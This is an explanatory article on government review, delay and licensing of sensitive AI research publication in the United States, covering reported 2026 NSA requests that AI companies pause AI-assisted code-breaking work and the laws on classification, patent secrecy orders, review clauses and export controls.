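# Government review and licensing of the publication of sensitive AI research

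## What is government review of research publication, and which AI research is called sensitive?

In government review of research publication, a public authority examines scientific work before it is published and sometimes delays, cuts or blocks it. A narrower term, pre-publication review, means that an outside authority examines a manuscript before its authors make it public, whether or not that authority can forbid publication. Governments have mostly turned to such powers for research with clear military uses, as in nuclear physics and cryptography, and later for some research on dangerous microbes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has joined these fields because some of its results could help an attacker as soon as they are published.

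Five kinds of AI research are most often called sensitive. Code-breaking research looks for weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, says it is not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Research on software flaws uses models to find programming errors that could let an intruder into a computer. Biological design uses models to propose new proteins, genes or viruses, which might serve as medicines or as weapons. Jailbreaking research looks for inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. The fifth kind, research on training methods that make models more capable, is the vaguest, because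 the harm depends on what a stronger model might later do. It is the main target in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could police an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) lists technologies that the US government considers critical to national security and wants the country to lead in. They include large language models, autonomous cyber capabilities, post-quantum cryptography (codes meant to withstand quantum computers) and protein design. The list also includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and "adversarial robustness", which most people would consider safety work. It was not designed to identify papers that need review, and using it for that purpose would cover a large part of AI research. Where the boundary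 should be is still disputed.

### One project, from grant to release

Suppose a university group applies for a federal grant to train a language model to find flaws in widely used software. The funding agency can refuse, attach conditions, or decide at the outset that only people with a security clearance should have access to the work. Much of the security checking at this stage concerns people and partners. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, gives its reviewers a table of four factors: foreign talent-recruitment programmes, foreign funding, patents filed abroad, and ties to organisations on US government blacklists. The table does not include whether the result would be dangerous to publish.

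A government could also step in once a group has funding and is running its experiments, though it would have trouble knowing when. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the same laboratory can count as a "deemed export" and require a licence. Scher lists more intrusive possibilities for a future treaty, such as registering research plans in advance, automated review of code and monitoring what AI chips are doing. He also cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

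When the model works and finds a serious flaw, only the group knows about it at first. A government would gain most from hearing about the flaw at this stage, but it usually depends on the researchers to get in touch. If they apply for a patent, the patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding them to disclose the application's contents. Otherwise, the researchers decide whether to disclose the work.

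The group writes up the result and posts a preprint, a manuscript made public before other scientists have checked it. The last good time for a review meant to keep the finding private is just before posting, because readers will copy the preprint within hours. At about the same time, the group submits the manuscript to a conference, whose volunteer reviewers may be in several countries, so even a submission without a preprint shows the work to outsiders. The published paper follows months later and often adds little to the preprint. The group may release the code or the trained model with the preprint, long after it, or never. This release gives a government another chance to object, and it sometimes matters more than the paper.

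### The instruments, ranked by force

The table ranks the tools governments can use in these cases by legal force, from voluntary courtesies to prohibitions, using broadly American terms.

| Instrument | What the government does | What a researcher risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary notice | Hears of a finding from researchers who choose to report it | Nothing, since no duty exists |
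| Requested delay | Asks the authors to wait, or to leave something out | No legal penalty, perhaps some goodwill |
| Contractual review | Reads the manuscript under terms the researchers accepted with the money | Breach of contract and loss of funding |
| Export licence | Requires permission before controlled technical information reaches foreigners | Fines or prosecution |
| Classification | Marks information as secret and limits it to people with a security clearance | Loss of clearance, and in some cases prosecution |
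| Outright ban | Forbids publication by law or court order, whoever paid for the work | Prosecution or contempt of court |

The mildest of these is in use for AI today. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and then continued in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". The statement doesn't mention an order or a licence.

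A publication licence is official permission without which publishing is unlawful. An export licence becomes a publication licence when the rules control what a paper contains and no exemption applies, though in the United States openly published science is usually exempt. An outright ban is the clearest case of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint.

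The powers in the lower rows of the table have more legal force, but legal force is a poor guide to pressure, and those in the upper rows may well affect publication more. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill for the next product, may find a request hard to decline. A university scientist may spend weeks arguing over one clause in a grant without ever meeting an export official.

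### Publishing a finding and releasing a model

A reader can learn from a research finding that a method works, how well it works, and how to repeat it. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model and use its abilities without understanding how they came about. The distinction matters in law and in practice, because a paper is speech in a fairly ordinary sense, whereas a downloadable model looks more like a product.

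Many AI papers link to code, and some to weights, so that anyone can check the result. Attaching code to a paper that describes a flaw-finding system in general terms may cut a would-be attacker's work from months of engineering to an afternoon. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, stresses that sharing can be partial. A laboratory can publish what a model can do but not how it was trained, let outsiders send the model questions without giving them the weights, or release weaker versions first. The review also points out that a laboratory can later release a paper or model it has withheld, but cannot take back one it has released.

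A government worried about a research finding also has some reason to worry about the model behind it. Anthropic says the cryptographic weaknesses turned up while the two companies were testing unreleased models. If a model can find a weakness once, a member of the public with access to that model might get it to do so again, and withholding the paper would then achieve little. VandeHei reports that the NSA already scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". That is review of a product launch, which a government could do without reading a manuscript. Reviewing papers and reviewing models become a single question only when the same officials, or the same law, deal with both.

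### How AI researchers publish

In much of science, a paper spends months with a journal before anyone outside sees it, and a government could in principle use that time to review it. AI research mostly lacks this delay because researchers upload preprints to public servers, chiefly arXiv, where they usually appear within days. The servers' moderators check that a submission is a scientific paper in roughly the right category, but they don't assess what a criminal could do with it.

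AI research is formally published at conferences more than in journals. The largest, such as NeurIPS and ICML, have one submission deadline a year and announce decisions about three or four months later. Authors may generally post a preprint in the meantime. Many groups finish the manuscript in the last hours before the deadline, so a government review that needed even two weeks with the finished text would make them miss it. The next suitable conference might be months away, and a rival group may have published the same idea by then. Review would still be possible, but it would have to start before a manuscript exists, or the conference calendar would have to change.

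Wasil and colleagues list four advantages of publishing research openly, which are wider access, quicker detection of mistakes, reproducible results and faster progress, though they also consider faster progress a danger in advanced AI research.

Company laboratories, which do much of the research at the frontier, decide for themselves what to publish. Commercial secrecy, like caution, is often a reason to withhold results. As early as 2023, as Wasil and colleagues noted, Anthropic said that it rarely published work on making models more capable, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to end its habit of open publication. More recently, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods in the case of the cryptographic weaknesses. A government can reach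 a handful of companies by telephone, which it could never do with every university group in the field. But a rule that applied only to manuscripts on their way to publication would miss whatever the companies never meant to publish, including results that officials might badly want to know about.

### The American default: National Security Decision Directive 189

US policy on publishing government-funded research starts with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). President Ronald Reagan issued the one-page order when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was using American science to develop its weapons. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet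 Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss.

The directive defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily "published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results owners ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant or contract, and must review the question periodically while the work continues. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable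 U.S. Statutes".

This arrangement is appealing because scientists should know before they start whether their work is secret, and if it is not, no official should censor the results at the end. But the exception for statutes is wide, because it includes export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Agencies can also avoid the promise by describing the work differently. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon has created contract terms under which a project does not count as fundamental research if it includes controlled unclassified information, which is material that is not secret but that agencies must still protect.

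NSDD-189 appears to be still in force. No revocation has come to light, and the Pentagon, at least, has continued to affirm it. In May 2010 Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, told the military services not to restrict the disclosure of fundamental research unless it was classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010). Guidance that the department cleared for release in August 2025 repeats the commitment. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the guidance tells officials to avoid publication reviews and export-control conditions on fundamental research unless a statute or regulation requires them. It also tells them to presume that all basic research, and applied research on a university campus, is fundamental. The Department of War still took its definition of fundamental research from the directive in 2026.

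The evidence from the White House is weaker. Its August 2026 strategy says that American research "remains open", but the chapter on protecting research builds on a newer presidential memorandum about foreign interference and does not mention NSDD-189. The directive is also presidential policy, not an act of Congress, so a president could withdraw it alone.

For AI, the more immediate limit is the directive's scope. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, which includes the imaginary group with its grant. It doesn't cover a company that trains a model with its own money and treats the method as a trade secret, and either the private funding or the secrecy would be enough to exclude it. NSDD-189 contains no promise that such a company can publish freely, and no procedure for officials to ask it to delay publication.

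## What has the US National Security Agency asked of AI companies about code-breaking research?

Journalists reported in late 2026, citing mostly anonymous sources, that the NSA had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research that uses AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. The agency has reportedly also shown the companies draft rules for future research of this kind. The NSA disputes the reports of a pause, and as of 8 December nobody had published an order, a letter or the text of a rule.

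A pause goes further than publication review, which can keep a result from readers but doesn't stop researchers from getting it. One of the draft rules is closer to review because it would let the NSA see important findings first.

The agency both breaks foreign codes and advises on the encryption that protects classified US networks, so a newly found weakness could help one part of the agency while creating an emergency for another.

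### The reported pauses

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a national-security event in Maryland, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency then had a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. Kosiba did not say which companies had joined.

According to VandeHei, who names no sources, private talks about cryptography had already begun by then. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the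 work and finish it. The administration then asked the companies to pause, he writes, but he could not tell whether all of them did.

OpenAI's pause was the first to become public. On 30 November, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that the reporters had seen an internal message. In it, Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff to keep any such work "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment.

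That story did not establish who had wanted the pause. On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had some weeks earlier asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted the companies to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it. The NSA may therefore have wanted what seems more like a smaller and more secret programme than a complete pause.

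Reuters published the fullest account on 6 December, which Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, and that Google had halted nearly all its cryptography research in November. Only one of them said that Anthropic paused in October.

There is fairly good evidence that the companies paused something, including a document in OpenAI's case, but weaker evidence about who asked, when, and in what words. Several newsrooms have reported similar accounts, but they may all have spoken to the same few people.

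### What Anthropic published

On the same day that OpenAI's pause came to light, Anthropic published a set of papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased versions of its model Claude helped produce the results, which include a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards. The company said there was no real-world risk to today's security.

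On 16 November, two weeks before publishing the papers, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of outside cryptographers. It also showed them to the US government before publication, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). CIRG had its response ready on the day of publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group judged that the attack fell far short of compromising the current standards and advised organisations to continue moving to them. It also welcomed research of this kind from AI companies, "with responsible disclosure of the results".

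This is close to the fastest that coordinated disclosure can be. Independent experts had two weeks to check for an emergency, and when they found none, the work was released to everyone. Some security specialists still complained that the announcement was too alarming, given how far off large quantum computers are, but they could make that complaint because the papers were available to them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also openly described a weakness that another of its models found in a proposed signature scheme.

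Anthropic reportedly paused its cryptography research in October, but it shared and published major results in November. The company may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may have covered only the older cryptography that most of the internet still uses. No public account settles this, and none suggests that officials tried to stop the lattice papers.

### What the companies held back

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced that AI companies had also disclosed to them "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Separately, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum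 cryptography, and to find and remove several older methods. It did not claim that anyone had broken those methods. The same day, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged other organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Matishak and Martin wrote that day that it was unclear whether the warning concerned the lattice papers. According to Faisal, the Financial Times then reported that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted it.

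On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's civilian encryption standards, said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It too asked organisations to hurry. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to discuss only the published lattice work. If so, NIST had not publicly addressed the findings that had caused the alarm.

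Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. The post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies also promised to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

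The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected systems and the exact dates of discovery. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, but they may have worried that a date could help a rival work out which generation of model was strong enough to find the weakness. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's claim that the lattice results are harmless for now, as the cryptographers of CIRG did, but they cannot check the claim that the unpublished weaknesses pose no immediate threat. A few people know more. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the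 findings have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

Other specialists tried to work out the secret from the list of methods the NSA wanted removed. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Secrecy may have protected the methods, but it left investors and specialists guessing. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will now rush a huge upgrade and break things that work.

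### The proposed rules

Everything known about the NSA's draft rules comes from anonymous sources, mainly two who spoke to Reuters. Those two described three proposals, which the agency had already shared with AI companies.

**Security clearances.** People in the AI industry would need a US government clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Private employees often hold clearances for secret government contracts, but officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Companies that employ cryptographers from all over the world would have to seek exemptions or confine important research to American staff. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Clearance holders also usually promise to limit what they disclose, so the requirement could restrict what they publish.

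Under a **first look**, the NSA would see any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking before others did. This is the proposal closest to pre-publication review, and its effect depends on details that nobody has reported: who would decide which findings are significant, whether the agency could ask for a delay or only read the findings, and whether a delay would have a time limit. In the lattice case, Anthropic consulted both outside cryptographers and the government before publishing. Under a strict first look, the cryptographers would presumably have had to wait until the NSA had seen the findings.

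A first look would also let the NSA learn of a weakness before the people who could fix it. The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for intelligence work, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy. The NSA's head start would matter less if the companies could still warn others in the meantime.

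The draft rules would require companies to restrict paying users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Companies are already doing some of this. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. When Reuters asked OpenAI about the draft rules, the company pointed to that statement and declined to say more.

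The third proposal would probably affect the most people, because many academic cryptographers have no access to the companies' internal models and use the commercial ones. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) reported that the NSA's directive would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, leaving such work to the agency and researchers it approved, but Reuters could not establish how widely the agency meant its rules to apply. Even if the rules applied that broadly, the research itself would remain legal, and a professor could still do the mathematics by hand or with a freely downloadable model, though without the best tools.

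### Who would enforce them

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Democracy Now! described the NSA's legal authority as unclear. Existing laws, particularly those on export control and classification, might provide some of that authority, but no report has tied the proposals to any of them.

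The rules might work for a while without a legal basis, because a company that expects the NSA to examine its next model has a reason to accommodate the agency's requests about research. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Such a request would be hard to challenge, since there may be no written decision to take to court. But a company could stop complying if its competitors did, and a university group that never needed the agency's goodwill might not comply at all.

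The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, but by 8 December it was publicly disputing the reports that it had asked for a pause. Barrett reports that the agency also denies slowing AI. That denial could be true even if the NSA had asked for everything the anonymous sources described, because code-breaking is a small part of what AI companies do. The two companies' joint statement doesn't establish whether the NSA asked for a pause either, since it mentions neither a pause nor a request for one.

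Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming that the government had intervened. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he described how such work should proceed, and "who sees what when", as "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". Altman is in a position to know, and his remark implies that officials have decided something, but he did not say what.

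### The case for leaving it to the government

Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and treats it as something of an exception because the state has so much at stake in encryption. On this view, a company that happens to find a way to break encryption should not decide alone what happens next. Someone could accept this argument for cryptography and reject it for biology or for new training methods.

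VandeHei adds a practical reason, which is that the NSA is, in his view, the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. He calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", despite its secrecy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the NSA and leads President Trump's task force on AI. He called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security and to the country's commercial lead.

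The fear of theft also gives the government a reason to stop research instead of just reviewing papers. If a rival could steal a half-finished attack from a company's computers, reviewing the finished paper would come too late. The strength of this reason depends on the companies' security, which outsiders can hardly judge.

### The objections

Soghoian mainly objects that the policy cannot work, because foreign companies would be free to do what American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in the first week of December that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her approvingly in the same statement in which they decline to publish their methods, and they point out that "American labs are not the only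 research labs".

One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures held for cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two thirds of the American lead. But the 90 days refers to AI models in general, and the lead in cryptography could be longer or shorter. There is separate evidence on whether, and how soon, rivals rediscover withheld results.

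Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is more concerned with defence. He argues that cryptographers learn which systems to trust by finding weaknesses, so limits on the search could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, also gives two historical reasons to distrust official control. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's secret influence on a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST then withdrew.

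Both cases give good reason to suspect the NSA's motives, but neither tests the present proposals, because in each the government wanted access to encrypted messages and did not ask researchers to withhold a discovery. The dispute of 1977–81 over the NSA's wish to see academic cryptography papers before publication is a closer precedent.

The lattice papers illustrate Castro's point about defence. In their assessment, CIRG's cryptographers asked researchers to keep examining whether these or other techniques could threaten the new standards. The government wants everybody to adopt those standards quickly, so it has an unusually strong interest in learning soon of any flaw. If the pauses cover such work, some of the best tools for finding flaws are going unused while the world switches to the new standards. AI researchers and cryptographers have voiced frustration about the pauses, according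 to Reuters' sources. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies as well as independent experts think research controls would hurt national security.

Supporters and critics are partly arguing about different things. Few critics demand that Anthropic and OpenAI publish a working method immediately. Castro wants "responsible disclosure", which can include a period of silence while people repair their systems. The two sides disagree more sharply over stopping the search for new weaknesses and letting the NSA control who may take part in it. A government could withhold the details of a known weakness without doing either.

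Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. He also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them. If it did, a pause might protect an intelligence source as much as the public, and only people with access to classified information could tell the difference.

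## Which laws already let the United States stop or delay a research paper?

No US law gives officials a general right to read scientific papers before publication and forbid the ones that worry them. The government has several narrower powers, each of which depends on a fact about the work, such as who paid for it, whether its author holds a security clearance, or whether someone has applied for a patent. Two papers with the same contents can therefore be in different legal positions. Courts have tested few of these powers against the constitutional right to free speech.

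| Power | Who decides | How long it lasts | Criminal penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with authority to classify | 10 years by default, usually 25 at most | Up to 10 years in prison for most leaks | The agency, then an interagency panel |
| Nuclear secrecy | Congress, by statute; the Department of Energy can declassify | Until the department declassifies the data | Up to 10 years in prison, or life for intent to harm the country | A request to the department, or a defence in court |
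| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency, through the patent office | One year, renewable without limit | Up to 2 years in prison and a $10,000 fine | The patent office, then the Secretary of Commerce |
| Review clause | The agency that employs, clears or pays the author | As long as the agreement runs, sometimes for life | None for skipping review alone, but possible loss of job, clearance or earnings | The agency, then the courts |
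| Export licence | The Commerce Department, in most cases | Until officials grant a licence or drop the requirement | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | An under secretary at the department |

### Classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for marking information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Those rules still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.

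An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must own or control the information, or it must be "produced by or for" the government.

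The categories would cover a good deal of AI research. They include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters "relating to the national security". The ownership condition protects most private work. If a mathematician without a clearance uses her own money to find an attack on a cipher, the government neither owns nor commissioned the result. Officials can classify their own analysis of it, but this order does not let them classify her copy of the result.

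The NSA's draft rules would reportedly let officials classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at AI companies, but the executive order offers no obvious way to classify research that a company funds with its own money. The NSA could get around this limit by bringing the research under a government contract, because the results would then count as produced for the government.

The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This limit would not protect a new method for factoring large numbers, which is basic research but clearly related to national security because some widely used encryption depends on factoring being hard. It gives much more protection to research on why language models make arithmetic mistakes.

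A separate provision covers results that turn out to be more sensitive than anyone expected. A contractor or grant-holder who produces information they believe needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This is the nearest thing in the order to a review of a finished paper, but the duty depends on the researcher's own belief, so a researcher who sincerely thinks the result is harmless does not have to report it under this provision.

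An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, but an author cannot sue to enforce that rule. "Authorized holders", people who are already allowed to see the information, can formally challenge its classification. They can ask for an impartial review and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose procedures ISOO revised in August 2026. A foreign co-author who has just lost access would have difficulty using this process.

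The prison sentences come mainly from the Espionage Act and related laws, not from the order. One of those laws specifically covers information about codes and ciphers. It applies to anyone, including people who never worked for the government, but only if the information is classified.

### Nuclear weapons information

Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret until the government declassifies it, even if nobody has marked it and, on the usual reading, even if the author never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

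If officials learn that someone is about to publish Restricted Data, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. The government did so in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

Few AI papers deal with anything this law covers. The most likely exception is a paper that tests whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the model worked out an accurate design detail from published physics, its answer would arguably be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. The researchers might also need someone with a clearance to tell them whether the answer was accurate enough to be secret.

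The Department of Energy has sometimes let secrecy begin later. Under procedures that date from around 1970, researchers could work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities of nuclear material. A similar rule for AI research could impose secrecy only when a method reached a certain level of performance. But Congress has not passed a born-secret law for AI or cryptography.

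### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions as well as government ones, as the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out. The act applies when an inventor files a patent application. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies.

The patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). While the order lasts, the patent office does not publish the application or grant the patent. The inventor may not publish the invention elsewhere, so the order also stops any paper that would reveal it. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent claim and face prosecution.

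Secrecy orders come in three types. One lets the inventor file in certain friendly countries and mainly prevents unlawful exports. Another applies the handling rules for classified information, and the third covers everything else. An agency can renew any of them each year by telling the patent office that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can petition to disclose the invention to particular people or to have the order lifted, but the patent office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency, often the one that asked for the order. The inventor can also claim compensation.

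At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to USPTO figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of them, and the NSA requested two. None of the new orders went to a private inventor, but from 2020 to 2024 private inventors received 76 of 674 new orders, or about one in nine. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a later total of 6,543 and reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025, but doesn't cite a source.

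The simplest way for an AI researcher to avoid a secrecy order is not to apply for a patent. Many AI methods are hard to patent anyway, since US law doesn't allow patents on pure mathematics, and companies often prefer to keep a method as a trade secret. A researcher can also publish first. US law allows inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, and by then a secrecy order would have little left to keep secret. But many other countries refuse patents on anything already public.

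Under the same act, someone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file a patent application for it in another country, unless six months have passed since a US filing without a secrecy order. The process is mostly routine. The USPTO expects almost 7,000 requests a year for a quick licence without a matching US application, and about five petitions to lift a secrecy order. Sending a manuscript to a foreign journal does not require this licence.

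### Review clauses in jobs, clearances and contracts

Most pre-publication review in the United States applies because the writer agreed to it. Many government employees agree to it as a condition of seeing classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which calls the process increasingly onerous and internally contradictory.

The duty depends on what the person signed. The basic non-disclosure form requires signers to ask before disclosing information if they are unsure whether it is classified. The form for the most sensitive intelligence requires them to submit any writing that touches on the subject, including fiction. The agency then has up to 30 working days to respond. The duty continues after the person leaves the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer, had earned from a book he published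 without review, even though the government didn't accuse him of revealing anything classified.

A company cryptographer who signed the stricter form to meet the NSA's draft clearance requirement would have to let the government review related papers for the rest of their life.

Contractors can have similar duties even when their work is unclassified. The Pentagon's long-standing disclosure clause bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without written approval. The contractor must ask at least ten business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for an answer. It exempts work that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research. An ordinary grant from the National Science Foundation, which funds much university computer science, doesn't give the agency a right to approve the paper.

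These clauses may be the government's most effective power, because the author has already agreed to them. Officials don't need to show that a paper is dangerous before asking to see it. But the clauses bind only people who signed them.

### Export controls as a licence on sharing

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the rules control. Emailing a design to a colleague abroad can therefore be an export. Under the deemed-export rule, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a conversation in an American laboratory can also be an export. Permanent residents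 of the United States don't count as foreign.

Whether a release needs a licence depends on the technology, the country and sometimes the intended use. Most machine-learning methods are not on the department's control list. The list does include tools designed to defeat encryption, and technology for developing them, so an unpublished code-breaking method could need a licence. It also covers some technology for software that breaks into computers, but an exemption lets people report a flaw across borders to those responsible for fixing it. Once someone applies, officials have 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president.

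Two exclusions exempt most academic papers from these rules. One, for published work, generally exempts unclassified technology once the public can obtain it and share it freely. Before publication, authors may send a manuscript they intend to publish to editors, reviewers and co-authors abroad. They don't need the department's permission to publish, though some encryption software has special rules.

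The other exclusion covers fundamental research and matters most before a paper is written. Without it, a university might need a licence each time a foreign student learned something new in the laboratory. The regulations define fundamental research much as the 1985 Reagan directive did, but also require that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

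A university can lose this exclusion if a company pays for a project and reserves the right to block publication. The results then stop qualifying as fundamental research because the researchers are no longer free to publish them, even if the company never uses its veto. If the project produces technology on the control list, the university may need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student can see it. The regulations are more lenient towards a sponsor who only wants to check that a manuscript doesn't reveal its confidential information, or to delay publication briefly while someone files a patent application. The results qualify again when the restriction expires.

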